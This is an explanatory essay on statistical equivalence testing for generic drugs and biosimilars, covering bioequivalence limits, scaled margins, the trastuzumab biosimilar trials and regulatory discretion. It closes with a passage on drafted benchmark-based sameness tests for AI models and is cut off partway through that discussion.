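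The power approach's error rate was also easy to underestimate. Many people thought a product right at the edge of the margin had a 5% chance of passing, because the test for a difference used that level. Schuirmann calculated that the chance could reach 6% with 12 volunteers and nearly 10% with 42, and would approach 20% in very large studies. A rule for AI models that combined "no significant difference" with a minimum number of benchmark questions would have the same flaws. Beyond the minimum, each extra question would make it harder for a near-match to count as a match.

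### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative begins by assuming that the products are not equivalent. As before, d is the true difference, here the generic's average minus the original's, and δ is the margin. The single claim "not equivalent" splits into two null hypotheses:

- the generic delivers too little, d ≤ −δ;
- the generic delivers too much, d ≥ +δ.

The statistician tests each hypothesis at the 5% level and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. Write D for the observed difference, s for the within-subject standard deviation and n for the number of volunteers. In a balanced crossover, the standard error of D is

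SE = s × √(2/n).

The data rule out "too little" if (D + δ)/SE is at least t, and "too much" if (δ − D)/SE is at least t. Here t is a cut-off from Student's t distribution, which a result at the edge of the margin would exceed only 5% of the time. It is about 1.72 with 24 volunteers. Rearranging the two conditions gives

D − t × SE ≥ −δ and D + t × SE ≤ +δ.

The left-hand sides of these two inequalities are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval for d, which leaves 5% in each tail. Both tests therefore pass exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin, and regulators usually state the rule that way.

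The chance of wrongly passing a product is at most 5%, even though the test uses a 90% interval rather than the usual 95%. The true difference cannot be both too low and too high, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of rejecting it by mistake is at most 5%.

With this method, a more precise study always improves an equivalent product's chance of passing. Even identical products usually fail if the study is imprecise. Schuirmann found that in a crossover study with 12 volunteers and within-subject variation of 25%, two identical products would have slightly less than a 25% chance of passing, which he called disappointing. He also pointed out that failure does not prove that the products differ, and that another study might still show that they are equivalent.

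A rival method by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson gave companies a better chance of passing, but it could also pass inadequate studies. It used the gap between the two tests' p-values (a p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true). In Schuirmann's example, a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 passes because the gap is only 0.04. Schuirmann objected that an inadequate study should have no chance of success. He conceded that the rival method did better in moderately imprecise studies and thought a compromise might be best, but regulators adopted his method.

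### Where 80–125% comes from

Statisticians run these tests on logarithms because drug exposure is multiplicative. Total exposure equals the absorbed dose divided by a measure of how quickly the body clears the drug. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of two drug products' exposures into a difference, which standard methods can handle. It also shortens the long upper tail that blood levels usually have.

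The 20% figure is older than the switch to logarithms. In 1987 Schuirmann still described the common criterion as plus or minus 20%, or ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. On the natural log scale these limits are lopsided, since ln(0.80) is −0.223 and ln(1.20) is only +0.182. The FDA's answer was to apply the same 20% in both directions. The generic must deliver no less than 80% of what the original does, and the original must deliver no less than 80% of what the generic does. The latter condition caps the ratio of generic to original at 1/0.80, which is 1.25. Since ln(1.25) is +0.223, the margin on the log scale is

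δ = 0.223, or 80–125% as a ratio.

The 20% figure is a judgement, although the arithmetic is exact. Davit and colleagues attribute it to a decision by FDA medical experts that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in blood concentration would not be clinically significant. They cite no trial from which the figure was calculated. Schuirmann insisted that experts in medicine and pharmacy, not statisticians, should set the limits.

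Medical judgement could not produce one correct margin for nearly all drugs, because patients tolerate changes in some drugs far better than in others. The general 20% margin is therefore a convention, though it has a clinical rationale. The 5% error rate is also a convention. An AI regulator could easily copy the formula, but it would still have to decide how large a gap in capability matters, just as drug regulators must decide again what difference matters for other purposes, such as clinical trials.

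### One ratio, two results

Suppose that 24 volunteers complete a crossover and that the generic's average exposure is 0.95 times the original's. If within-subject variation is 25%, the standard deviation on the log scale is about 0.246 and the standard error is

0.246 × √(2/24) ≈ 0.071.

Multiplying by 1.72 gives about 0.122 on either side of ln(0.95), which is −0.051. The interval runs from −0.173 to +0.071 on the log scale, or about 0.84 to 1.07 as a ratio. This is within the limits of 0.80 to 1.25, so the generic passes.

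Now suppose that within-subject variation is 45%. The standard error rises to about 0.124, and the interval widens to roughly 0.77 to 1.18. The generic fails because the lower end is below 0.80, although the observed ratio is still 0.95. The data do not rule out that this generic delivers less than 80% of the original's exposure, but they also do not show that it is worse than the other generic.

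With the same observed ratio of 0.95 and the same variation, a larger study of 36 volunteers would barely pass. But even if the true ratio were 0.95, a company couldn't count on observing exactly that, so it would need roughly 80 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing.

The FDA's limits of 20% below and 25% above the original apply to the whole confidence interval, though they are often mistaken for limits on the generic's average. With 24 volunteers and 25% variation, a generic passes only if the observed ratio lies between about 0.90 and 1.11. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that products whose averages differ by more than 12–13% are unlikely to pass.

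### Wider limits for highly variable drugs

Drugs with within-subject variation of 30% or more count as highly variable, and they are more likely to fail the ordinary test even when the products are equivalent. With variation of 45% and 24 volunteers, a product compared with itself would pass only about one time in eight. The manufacturer could improve the odds by recruiting many more people, but this is expensive and exposes more healthy volunteers to the drug.

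Regulators justify wider limits on the grounds that patients taking the original already experience large swings from one dose to the next. Since the drug has proved safe and effective anyway, it probably has a wide therapeutic window, a broad range of doses that help without doing serious harm. Both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore let the limits grow with the original's variability. Volunteers must take the original at least twice so that statisticians can measure this variability as s_R, the within-subject standard deviation on the log scale.

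The EMA widens the limits to exp(±0.760 × s_R) once variation exceeds 30%. It stops widening them at 50% variation, where they reach 69.84–143.19%. It allows this only for peak concentration, and the company must plan for it in advance and justify it clinically. The FDA allows scaling for peak and total exposure. It requires, with 95% confidence, that

d² ≤ (0.223/0.25)² × s_R²,

which amounts to limits of exp(±0.893 × s_R). The FDA sets no cap on the widening. Both agencies add a safeguard, which is that the observed ratio itself must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

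| Within-subject variation of the original | EMA limits for peak concentration | FDA limits implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80–125% | 80–125% |
| 35% | 77–129% | 74–135% |
| 45% | 72–139% | 68–147% |
| 50% | 70–143% | 66–152% |
| 60% | 70–143% | 61–164% |

At 45% variation, the example's interval of 0.77 to 1.18 would fall within both agencies' limits for peak concentration, but it would fail in Europe for total exposure.

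A drawback of scaling is that only the formula is fixed in advance, so the margin is unknown until the study has measured s_R. Measurement error in the laboratory also inflates s_R, so careless work can widen the limits. The EMA caps this widening. The FDA instead limits the observed ratio, which does less to rule out a large true difference.

### Tighter limits for drugs with a narrow range

For some drugs, the usual limits are too wide. Slightly too little warfarin, which prevents blood clots, leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and slightly too much can cause bleeding. For such drugs the EMA tightens the limits for total exposure to 90.00–111.11%, replacing 20% with 10% in the earlier derivation. It applies the same limits to peak concentration where the peak matters for safety, effect or monitoring.

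In 2009, Davit and colleagues defended generic substitution for these drugs as for any others, but in the early 2010s the FDA changed its position and introduced a scaled rule with limits of exp(±1.054 × s_R), where s_R measures how much the original varies within a patient. If that variation is 10%, the limits are about 90–111%; at 5%, they are about 95–105%. The generic must also meet the ordinary 80–125% rule, which stops the limits from becoming too wide when the original is more variable. The FDA also checks that the generic is not much more variable than the original, because day-to-day swings in a patient's drug levels can cause harm even if the average is right.

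These rules still differ between the US and Europe. M13A, which covers ordinary tablets and capsules, sets the range at 80.00–125.00% and leaves highly variable and narrow-range drugs to a later guideline, M13C. Three FDA officials, Zhang, Tampal and Raines, reported in *Navigating the Draft ICH M13B Additional Strengths Biowaiver Guideline* (2025) that work on M13C had begun in February 2025, and they expected a draft for consultation in June 2027.

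M13A took effect in the EU on 25 January 2025, according to EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024). The FDA began applying it in October 2024 and revised more than 800 of its product-specific guidances over the following year. The World Health Organization has its own draft, which a WHO committee may adopt at a meeting on 12–16 October 2026, according to the trade news item *WHO Working Document on Bioequivalence open for Public Consultation*.

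M13A also requires researchers to specify the statistical model and the rules for excluding volunteers before they see the results. They cannot drop a reading merely because it looks like an outlier. Without such rules, a company could keep the 80–125% margin and still choose an analysis that put its result within it.

### A match for each patient

All of the rules so far compare averages, which can match even when individual patients absorb the two products differently. Suppose that half of all patients absorb 25% more from the generic than from the original, and the other half absorb 20% less. On the log scale these differences cancel, so the average ratio is exactly 1. The generic could pass in a large enough study even though no patient who switched would get the same exposure as before.

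In the 1990s FDA scientists and others proposed individual bioequivalence as a remedy. Their criterion added three quantities: the squared difference between the averages, the variation between patients in how they respond to switching products, and any extra within-subject variation in the generic. It divided the total by the within-subject variation of the original and compared the result with a fixed limit. Estimating these quantities required volunteers to take each product more than once.

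The proposal had a serious weakness, because it allowed a generic that was less variable than the original a larger difference in the averages. There was also little evidence that patients' responses to switching differed enough to matter. After a long debate, the FDA went back to comparing averages in the early 2000s, although repeated dosing and scaling remain in the rules for highly variable drugs.

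Someone comparing AI models would meet the same problem if a model beat the reference on half of a benchmark's tasks and trailed it on the other half. Experience with individual bioequivalence shows that combining everything into one score may only move the problem elsewhere.

### The record of approved generics

Davit and colleagues collected 2,070 single-dose studies of oral generics that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. The generic's peak concentration and total exposure both averaged 1.00 times the original's. In individual studies, the ratio for total exposure ranged from 0.86 to 1.16, and the generic was within 10% of the original in 97.6% of studies. The ratio for peak concentration ranged from 0.83 to 1.18, and the generic was within 10% in 91.5% of studies.

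The abstract gives the average difference as 4.35% for the peak and 3.56% for total exposure, but the results section gives 4.57% and 3.23%. The results section is probably right, because combining the paper's separate averages for ordinary and slow-release products gives 4.57% and 3.24%.

These numbers are reassuring, though less so than they look. All nine authors worked for the FDA, and they counted only studies that had passed. Since a typical study can hardly pass unless the observed ratio is close to 1, the selection guarantees much of the agreement. Companies did not have to submit their failed studies at any point in those 12 years, so nobody could say how many there were. One manufacturer learned that its version of cyclosporine, a transplant drug, was not bioequivalent when patients took it in apple juice, and told the FDA two years after approval. Since 2009 applicants have had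 to submit every bioequivalence study on the product they want to sell. (Fraudulent studies are a separate problem.)

The observed differences also include chance error, so the true ones may well be smaller. Even two identical products would show an average difference of about 3% in studies with 30 volunteers and within-subject variation of 15%. In the 49 studies where total exposure differed by more than 10%, most of the drugs were highly variable and none had a narrow therapeutic range.

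Some studies have also tested whether patients do equally well on generics. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 49,673 people taking metoprolol, a heart drug, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events between brand-name and generic users. They also cite a study in which 182 patients switched to generic warfarin with no significant change in their clotting measurements. The metoprolol study is stronger evidence because it is much larger. The warfarin result is the kind of "no significant difference" that Schuirmann warned against. In a study of 975 Israeli patients, some needed a higher dose after switching to another generic warfarin.

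The best-known failure involved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a slow-release generic of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. Patients complained that they got worse after taking it, and in its first review the FDA attributed this mainly to natural changes in mood. In 2012 the agency reversed itself and announced that the product was not therapeutically equivalent to Wellbutrin XL. The company had tested only the 150 mg tablet, and the FDA had inferred from those results that the 300 mg tablet would match too. The 80–125% rule had not failed, because nobody had applied it to the 300 mg tablet.

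Such inferences are common because testing every strength would be costly. For ordinary immediate-release tablets, M13B sets conditions for not testing a strength, mainly that its composition and laboratory dissolution are similar to those of a tested strength. ICH's questions and answers on M13B, *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms*, date from August 2026.

Patient reports remain important because the FDA can do little testing of its own. When responding to reported treatment failures, the FDA said it lacked the resources to run independent clinical studies and the authority to make companies run them.

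### Generic against generic

Approval requires a company to compare its generic with the original drug, but not with other generics. But a pharmacy may change suppliers, so a patient can switch from one generic to another without ever taking the original.

In principle, two generics could both pass but fail when compared with each other. Suppose each is tested in a study with 24 volunteers and 25% variation, and they pass with observed ratios of 0.91 and 1.10. If a third study of the same size compared them directly and found the ratio these figures imply, about 1.21, the interval would run from roughly 1.07 to 1.37, and they would fail.

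Few pairs are likely to be so far apart. Across the 2,070 studies, the standard deviation of the ratios was 0.04 for total exposure and 0.06 for the peak. If two generics of the same drug varied independently by that much, about 95% of pairs would be within 11% of each other on total exposure and 17% on the peak. This estimate is rough because the studies covered many different drugs, and some will have a wider spread. For most medicines, it answers the objection well. For a drug with a narrow range, 17% could be too much, which is a further reason for tighter limits.

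Generics are also better protected than devices against the gradual drift that chains of predicates allow, because each new generic is normally compared with the original product and has to fall within the same margin of it. If the original has left the market, however, the FDA may choose another generic as the reference for the next company to match.

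## Biosimilars and evidence gathered in steps

The 80–125% rule works for ordinary drugs because a generic contains the same molecule as the original. Companies that make biological medicines cannot guarantee identical molecules, because they grow proteins such as antibodies in living cells, which attach sugars and other chemical groups in slightly varying ways. Even two batches from one factory differ a little. A biosimilar is another company's version of an approved biological medicine, and no single measurement can show that it matches the original. Regulators therefore have the company compare the two products on many properties, beginning in the laboratory, and ask for further evidence if the earlier results leave doubt.

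### A company's new batches against its old ones

The approach began with companies that changed how they manufactured their own medicines. After such a change, a company has to know whether the medicine is still the same, and repeating the clinical trials each time would be slow and expensive. ICH (2006) set out principles for this comparison in its Q5E guideline. Two versions are comparable if their quality attributes (measurable properties such as structure, purity and potency) are highly similar and the change has not harmed safety or efficacy, including through immune reactions.

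Q5E doesn't require the two versions to be identical, but existing knowledge must be "sufficiently predictive" to ensure that any differences don't matter to patients. Whether a small change in a sugar chain is acceptable may depend on whether scientists know what that sugar does. EMA (2007) describes the comparison as a sequential process that starts with quality studies and adds animal or clinical studies as necessary.

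Efficacy trials often aren't necessary. Since the 1990s, regulators have accepted major manufacturing changes to biological medicines without new efficacy trials. These changes include replacing the master cell bank, the frozen stock of cells from which all production starts. The EMA's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) treats such changes as scientifically close to developing a biosimilar.

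The FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025) explains that a biosimilar company will probably need more evidence than a company that changes its own manufacturing process. The company changing its own process knows that process in detail, while the biosimilar company has no direct knowledge of how the original is made and has to work backwards from batches it buys. An AI developer comparing an update with its own previous model would be like the company changing its own process, because it would have training records for both models, while a developer comparing its model with a rival's would be like the biosimilar company.

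### The legal standards

The EU authorised its first biosimilar in 2006 and had authorised more than 40 by 2019 (Barbier, Declerck and colleagues, *The arrival of biosimilar monoclonal antibodies in oncology*, 2019). The EMA applies the principles of Q5E and requires the company to demonstrate, or otherwise justify, that its product is comparable to the original in safety and efficacy.

The US followed in 2010, when it enacted the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act of 2009. The Act requires a biosimilar to be "highly similar" to the original, apart from minor differences in clinically inactive components, with "no clinically meaningful differences" in safety, purity and potency. The company must submit laboratory comparisons, a toxicity assessment and at least one clinical study, but the FDA may waive any of these.

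Neither of the two quoted phrases sets a numerical threshold. Congress also added a second, stricter status, "interchangeable", for products that a pharmacist may substitute without consulting the prescriber. The company must show that its product can be expected to give the same clinical result "in any given patient". For generics, comparisons of averages leave that question open.

### From the laboratory to the patient

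Trastuzumab, which Roche sells as Herceptin, shows how the steps work. It is an antibody that attaches to HER2, a protein that some breast tumours produce in excess. It blocks growth signals and attracts immune cells that kill the tumour cell. A year of treatment cost about €30,500 at Belgian list prices, so several companies developed copies, including Amgen's ABP 980 and Samsung Bioepis's SB3.

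The first step is to analyse the molecule. The company buys at least 10 batches of the original over several years (ideally 15 to 30, in the EMA's experience) and measures how much they vary. Both products must have the same chain of amino acids. The company ranks other attributes, such as sugars, folding and impurities, by how much a difference could harm patients. If nobody knows what an attribute does, the FDA wants it ranked higher.

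For most attributes that can be measured, the company then works out a quality range from the original's batches:

mean ± X × standard deviation,

where X is usually 3, and smaller for some high-risk attributes. Suppose the original's potency averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 4. The range is then 88 to 112. The FDA generally counts the attribute as a match if a sufficient share of the biosimilar's batches, for example 90%, fall inside. The EMA expects every batch to do so for highly critical attributes such as potency.

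Tests of function come next, because a chemical analysis can miss a difference in how the protein folds or behaves. *Functional and Nonclinical Similarity of ABP 980, a Biosimilar of Trastuzumab* (Jassem, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amgen's scientists tested how tightly ABP 980 bound to HER2, how it affected signalling in tumour cells, and how well immune cells attached to it. They also tested it on tumours in animals. They found it similar to Herceptin.

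The third step, pharmacokinetics, is the study of how much of the drug reaches the blood and how long it stays there. Here the biosimilar has to pass the generic drug's test, with a 90% interval inside 80–125%. The crossover design doesn't suit antibodies, since they remain in the body for a long time and an immune reaction to the first dose could affect the second. Each volunteer therefore receives only one product. In a study of 157 volunteers, ABP 980's exposure and peak concentration were 0.99 to 1.06 times Herceptin's, and SB3's ratios in 109 volunteers were 0.93 to 1.00. Every interval lay well inside the limits, whether the researchers had bought the Herceptin in Europe or in the US. (An American application needs a direct comparison with the American product, and the FDA does not let a company pool batches from both markets to widen its ranges.)

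This step can expose mistakes in the first. The EMA has seen several biosimilars miss the expected blood levels because their protein content differed from the original's. It now tells companies to measure the protein content of several batches of the original rather than rely on the label.

The fourth is the immune response. Patients sometimes form antibodies against a protein drug, and these can neutralise the drug or cause a reaction during infusion. Laboratory work predicts this poorly, so companies look for such antibodies in participants in the pharmacokinetic study. If the harmful antibodies tend to appear late, the study has to run longer and include more than one dose.

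Until recently, most biosimilars then went through a comparative efficacy trial, which compares results in patients given one product or the other. The trial is meant to detect a difference between the products, not to prove again that the medicine works. The EMA has therefore advised companies to choose a uniform group of patients and an early, sensitive measure of response rather than survival, which takes years to measure and depends on much besides the drug.

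### The FDA's attempt at a fixed margin

In 2017 the FDA tried to make the laboratory comparison more statistically rigorous. Its draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity* proposed sorting quality attributes into three tiers. The company would run a formal equivalence test on those with the greatest potential effect on patients, check the middle tier against quality ranges like those above, and compare the lowest tier by eye on graphs.

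For the top tier the FDA proposed the two one-sided tests that it uses for generics. The difference d is now the average of the biosimilar's batches minus the average of the original's, and the margin is

δ = 1.5 × σ_R,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the original's batches. With 10 batches of each product, equal variation and σ_R known, the standard error is σ_R × √(2/10), or about 0.45σ_R. The 90% interval then extends about 0.74σ_R to each side of the observed difference. To keep the whole interval within 1.5σ_R, the company needs an observed difference of no more than about 0.76σ_R. In the potency example, where σ_R is 4 units, the margin is 6 units and the two observed averages must lie within about 3 units of each other.

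The FDA said that the margin should ideally reflect the smallest difference that matters to patients, but for many attributes that difference is unknown. It therefore tied the margin to the original product's own variation. After trying several multipliers, it chose 1.5 for reasons more statistical than medical, because the resulting test performed reasonably with a practical number of batches. With 10 batches of each product and a true difference of only an eighth of σ_R, the biosimilar would have at least an 85% chance of passing.

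The margin had other weaknesses. It widened when the original varied more, as in the scaled rules for highly variable drugs. The company also had to estimate σ_R from the few batches it could buy, and the FDA admitted that ignoring the error in this estimate could push the rate of false passes above the intended 5%.

The agency kept most attributes out of the top tier because each added test makes a good copy more likely to fail at least one. If a product has 20 attributes, each with an independent 85% chance of passing, it will pass all 20 only about 4% of the time, even though it is a close match on every one. The same would happen to an AI model that had to prove equivalence separately on 20 benchmarks. Fewer formal tests make it easier for a good copy to pass, but someone then has to judge which attributes to test formally.

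Companies and industry groups, including Pfizer, Genentech, Boehringer Ingelheim and the Biosimilars Council, raised detailed questions about the draft (Brennan 2017, *Evaluating Analytical Similarity*). The FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018. It cited comments on the number of batches and the statistical methods, which could affect the cost and efficiency of development (FDA 2018). It promised "appropriate flexibility" in future guidance but did not say that the 1.5 multiplier was wrong.

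The FDA issued a new draft in 2019 and finalised it in September 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA finalizes guidance on therapeutic protein biosimilars*). The final guidance no longer uses tiers, though companies still rank attributes by risk. For attributes of high and moderate risk, the FDA suggests the quality range method, but a company may propose the equivalence test. The FDA now recommends at least 6 to 10 batches of the biosimilar, whereas the 2017 draft set a minimum of 10.

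The quality range allows a larger difference in averages than the withdrawn test did. If the biosimilar's batches vary as much as the original's, its true average can be 1.7 standard deviations from the original's mean and 90% of its batches will still fall within three standard deviations of that mean. With 10 batches of each, such a product would have failed the withdrawn test about 98% of the time. To address this, the FDA asks companies to aim for the centre of the original's distribution and to explain any lopsided result. Reviewers decide whether the explanation is good enough.

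### Two trials that crossed the upper margin

ABP 980 and SB3 both reached the last step, where each exceeded an upper equivalence limit because its results were too good. The ABP 980 trial, LILAC, enrolled women with early HER2-positive breast cancer. After 12 weeks of chemotherapy, they were randomly assigned to receive ABP 980 or Herceptin before surgery. Pathologists recorded a complete response if they found no remaining invasive cancer in the breast or nearby lymph nodes. The upper equivalence limits were 13 percentage points for the difference in response rates and 1.318 for their ratio (Kolberg, von Minckwitz and Hanes, 2019, *Phase 3 LILAC study sets standard for clinical evaluation of oncology biosimilars*).

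Pivot and colleagues published the SB3 trial in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in 2018. They analysed response in the breast alone in 800 patients. The limit for the difference was again 13 points, but the upper limit for the ratio was looser, at 1.546.

| Trial and assessment | Biosimilar | Herceptin | Difference in points (interval) | Ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LILAC, local pathologists | 48% | 41% | 7.3 (1.2 to 13.4) | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.37) |
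| LILAC, central laboratory | 48% | 42% | 5.8 (−0.5 to 12.0) | 1.14 (0.99 to 1.31) |
| SB3 | 51.7% | 42.0% | 10.7 (4.1 to 17.3) | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.46) |

(The intervals are 90% for LILAC and 95% for SB3. A 90% interval for SB3's difference would still have crossed 13.)

LILAC narrowly failed on both measures in its main analysis. By rough arithmetic, seven fewer responders among the 358 women on ABP 980 would have brought both results within the margins. SB3 passed on the ratio but failed on the difference, so the result for the same patients depended on the measure used. Both products would easily have passed a non-inferiority test, but regulators also care about the upper limit because a copy that is stronger than the original might have stronger side effects.

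Disagreement between pathologists is one possible explanation for the LILAC result. When a central laboratory assessed the tumour samples, both intervals fell within the margins. This is reassuring, but the central assessment was only a secondary analysis.

The other explanation is that Herceptin had changed. Kim and colleagues, who worked on SB3, analysed Herceptin batches with expiry dates from 2014 to 2019 and reported the results in *mAbs* in 2017. Batches with expiry dates up to July 2018 were consistent. In many of the later ones, the antibody's sugars were different and it was less effective at getting immune cells to kill tumour cells. If some patients in the comparison group received these weaker batches, their response rate would have been lower and the biosimilar would have looked better than it was.

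The mechanism is plausible, because the EMA also regards these sugars as critical to how such antibodies recruit immune cells. It also fits a later follow-up of the SB3 trial, in which patients who had received the altered Herceptin batches relapsed more often than those who had received unaltered ones. However, patients were not randomly assigned to batches, the groups were small, and the maker of SB3 stood to gain from the result. The evidence for LILAC is even weaker, and Kolberg and colleagues do not mention changes in Herceptin.

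The drift can also distort the laboratory comparison by widening the quality range. Suppose the original's batches have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and their average then shifts by 3 units. A company that samples equally from before and after the shift will calculate a standard deviation of about 1.8, so its quality range will be about 80% wider. The FDA tells companies to consult it if the original's average shifts significantly over time, and the EMA recommends that companies keep sampling no matter how many batches they already have.

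Neither missed margin prevented approval in Europe. The EMA recommended approving SB3 in September 2017 and ABP 980 in March 2018, based on the evidence as a whole.

LILAC also shows that an efficacy trial can establish little about rare harms. Before surgery, six women on ABP 980 had heart failure, compared with one on Herceptin. All the cases were mild or moderate, and Kolberg and colleagues consider the risk no higher than with Herceptin. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the difference isn't alarming, but there were far too few cases to show that the risks are the same.

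### Doing without the efficacy trial

Regulators in Europe and the US have since concluded that most biosimilars don't need this trial. The EMA's committee for human medicines released a draft of its reflection paper for consultation in March 2025 and adopted the final version on 16 March 2026. The FDA published its own draft, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, in October 2025 and lists it as not for implementation.

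The main argument is that modern laboratory methods can detect structural differences too small for any affordable trial to pick up. A protein's structure determines what it binds to and therefore what it does, so two proteins with the same structure should have the same effects. The LILAC trial analysed almost 700 patients, and its result still had an uncertainty of six points on either side. Halving that would have taken about 2,800 patients. The EMA adds that, in its experience, efficacy trials have generally contributed nothing pivotal to the decision.

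That experience is good evidence for products like those already approved, but weaker evidence for others, because companies usually ran the trials only after the laboratory results had come out well. The EMA therefore attaches conditions. Scientists must understand how the medicine works, be able to characterise its structure with sensitive methods, and have laboratory tests that reflect its effect in the body. The company needs a consistent manufacturing process and a comparison plan written in advance. It must still do the pharmacokinetic study and the immune measurements. A trial may also be necessary for medicines that scientists can't characterise well, or that act locally and barely enter the blood.

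The FDA's draft goes in the same direction. In 2015 the agency recommended an efficacy trial if doubt remained after the earlier steps, according to the law-firm note *FDA Seeks to Accelerate Biosimilar Development by Easing Data Requirements*. Under the new draft, a company could generally omit that trial if both products are highly purified and well characterised and a pharmacokinetic study is feasible, according to Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025). The draft covers only therapeutic proteins, but Latham & Watkins expect the FDA to extend its reasoning to other classes (*FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars*).

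The government also wants cheaper medicines, and expensive trials discourage competitors. A commentary on Mondaq, *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars*, calls the change "a calculated risk", meaning a commercial one. Other obstacles have also slowed the adoption of biosimilars in the US, so dropping the trials may not bring many more of them to patients.

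An AI regulator could not simply copy this change. The EMA can do without the trial because a biosimilar's structure predicts its effect. Researchers can't yet predict what a language model will be able to do by inspecting its parameters, so testing its behaviour remains the main evidence. By the EMA's criteria, a language model would be closer to the poorly understood medicines that still need a trial.

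### How much discretion is too much

American and European regulators both decide on the "totality of the evidence", and one objection is that this lets them reach almost any conclusion. The FDA says that missing a preset criterion does not by itself rule out a finding of similarity, and it can waive whole categories of evidence. Even under the 2017 draft, it reserved the right to adjust a margin that came out too wide or too narrow. After ABP 980 and SB3, a company refused for missing a margin could fairly ask why its explanation was not accepted.

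Defenders can point to limits on this freedom. The company has to write down beforehand which attributes it will compare, how it ranks them and what ranges it will use. The EMA also wants the plan to cover what happens if a critical attribute falls outside its range. It says that supporting data generally can't excuse a confirmed difference in the most critical attributes, and that a company can't use clinical results to justify a substantial difference in quality. A company also usually can't use a good result from a cruder test to offset a bad result from a sensitive one.

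Fixed rules can also lead to wrong decisions. If the drift explanation is right, strict use of the 13-point margin would have kept SB3 off the market because some batches of Herceptin had become weaker. A reviewer who can look at the batches as well as the response rates could notice this.

I find no comparable safeguard for the trial stage, where the reviewers had to decide how believable an explanation was after the results had missed the margin.

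 The safeguards are strongest in the laboratory, where the plan comes first.

The EMA has received more than 200 biosimilar applications over 20 years and describes the safety record of authorised biosimilars as excellent, though it is judging its own decisions. Most of those products had also been through an efficacy trial, so it is too early to tell from their record how well the shorter route works without one.

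## Sameness tests already drafted for AI models

Lawmakers and expert advisers have drafted at least four sameness tests for AI models. Outside experts wrote two of them for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) compares a model's benchmark scores with those of a chosen reference model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) compares a modified model with the original. The third test is a clause in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary EU code whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. The fourth and oldest is in an early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

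| Draft | What it compares | Reference | Margin | Who supplies the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | One score built from several benchmarks | A model the regulator chooses, GPT-4o in the example | None | The provider, with possible checks by the regulator |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Capability profiles, or answers to individual questions | The same model before modification | Left to policymakers | Not specified |
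| Code of Practice | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences | An earlier model that qualifies as safe | "Negligible" | The company, in a report to the Commission's AI Office |
| SB 1047, early version | Expected benchmark performance | A model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations | "Similar", undefined | The developer, at least initially |

### One score from four benchmarks

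The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues is the only one of the four that directly addresses the question in Article 3(64) of the AI Act, whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It relies on the fact that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If a common ability underlies most of the scores, a regulator can estimate that ability and compare models on a single number.

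For their example, the researchers ran four benchmarks on 33 models:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten answer options each;
- GPQA Diamond, hard science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH level 5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming tasks.

They combined the four results with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. They first standardised each benchmark, subtracting the average score of the 33 models and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the four standardised scores that varies most from one model to another. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise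 larger weights alone would increase the variation.) This component separates models that do well on all four benchmarks from models that do badly on all four.

The researchers interpret this component as general capability. The four benchmarks ended up with almost equal shares of the weight, from 23% to 26%, so the result is close to a plain average. Write P, G, M and H for a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then

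Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25.

The multipliers differ more than the weights do because the formula also undoes the standardisation. Models' GPQA scores varied less than their HumanEval scores, so an extra percentage point on GPQA counts for more. The −5.25 puts a model with average scores at zero.

To turn the score into a test, the regulator picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. The researchers picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, which scored 0.993. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached the threshold. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 3.107.

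### Three questions short

Mistral Large came tenth, with a score of 0.942. The gap of 0.051 is the sum of four differences:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on Mistral Large's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 69.7% | −0.099 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9% | 41.9% | −0.065 |
| MATH level 5 | 47.6% | 55.6% | +0.184 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 86.6% | −0.071 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Mistral Large could have closed the whole gap by answering about three more of them correctly, since

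0.051 / 3.27 × 198 ≈ 3.

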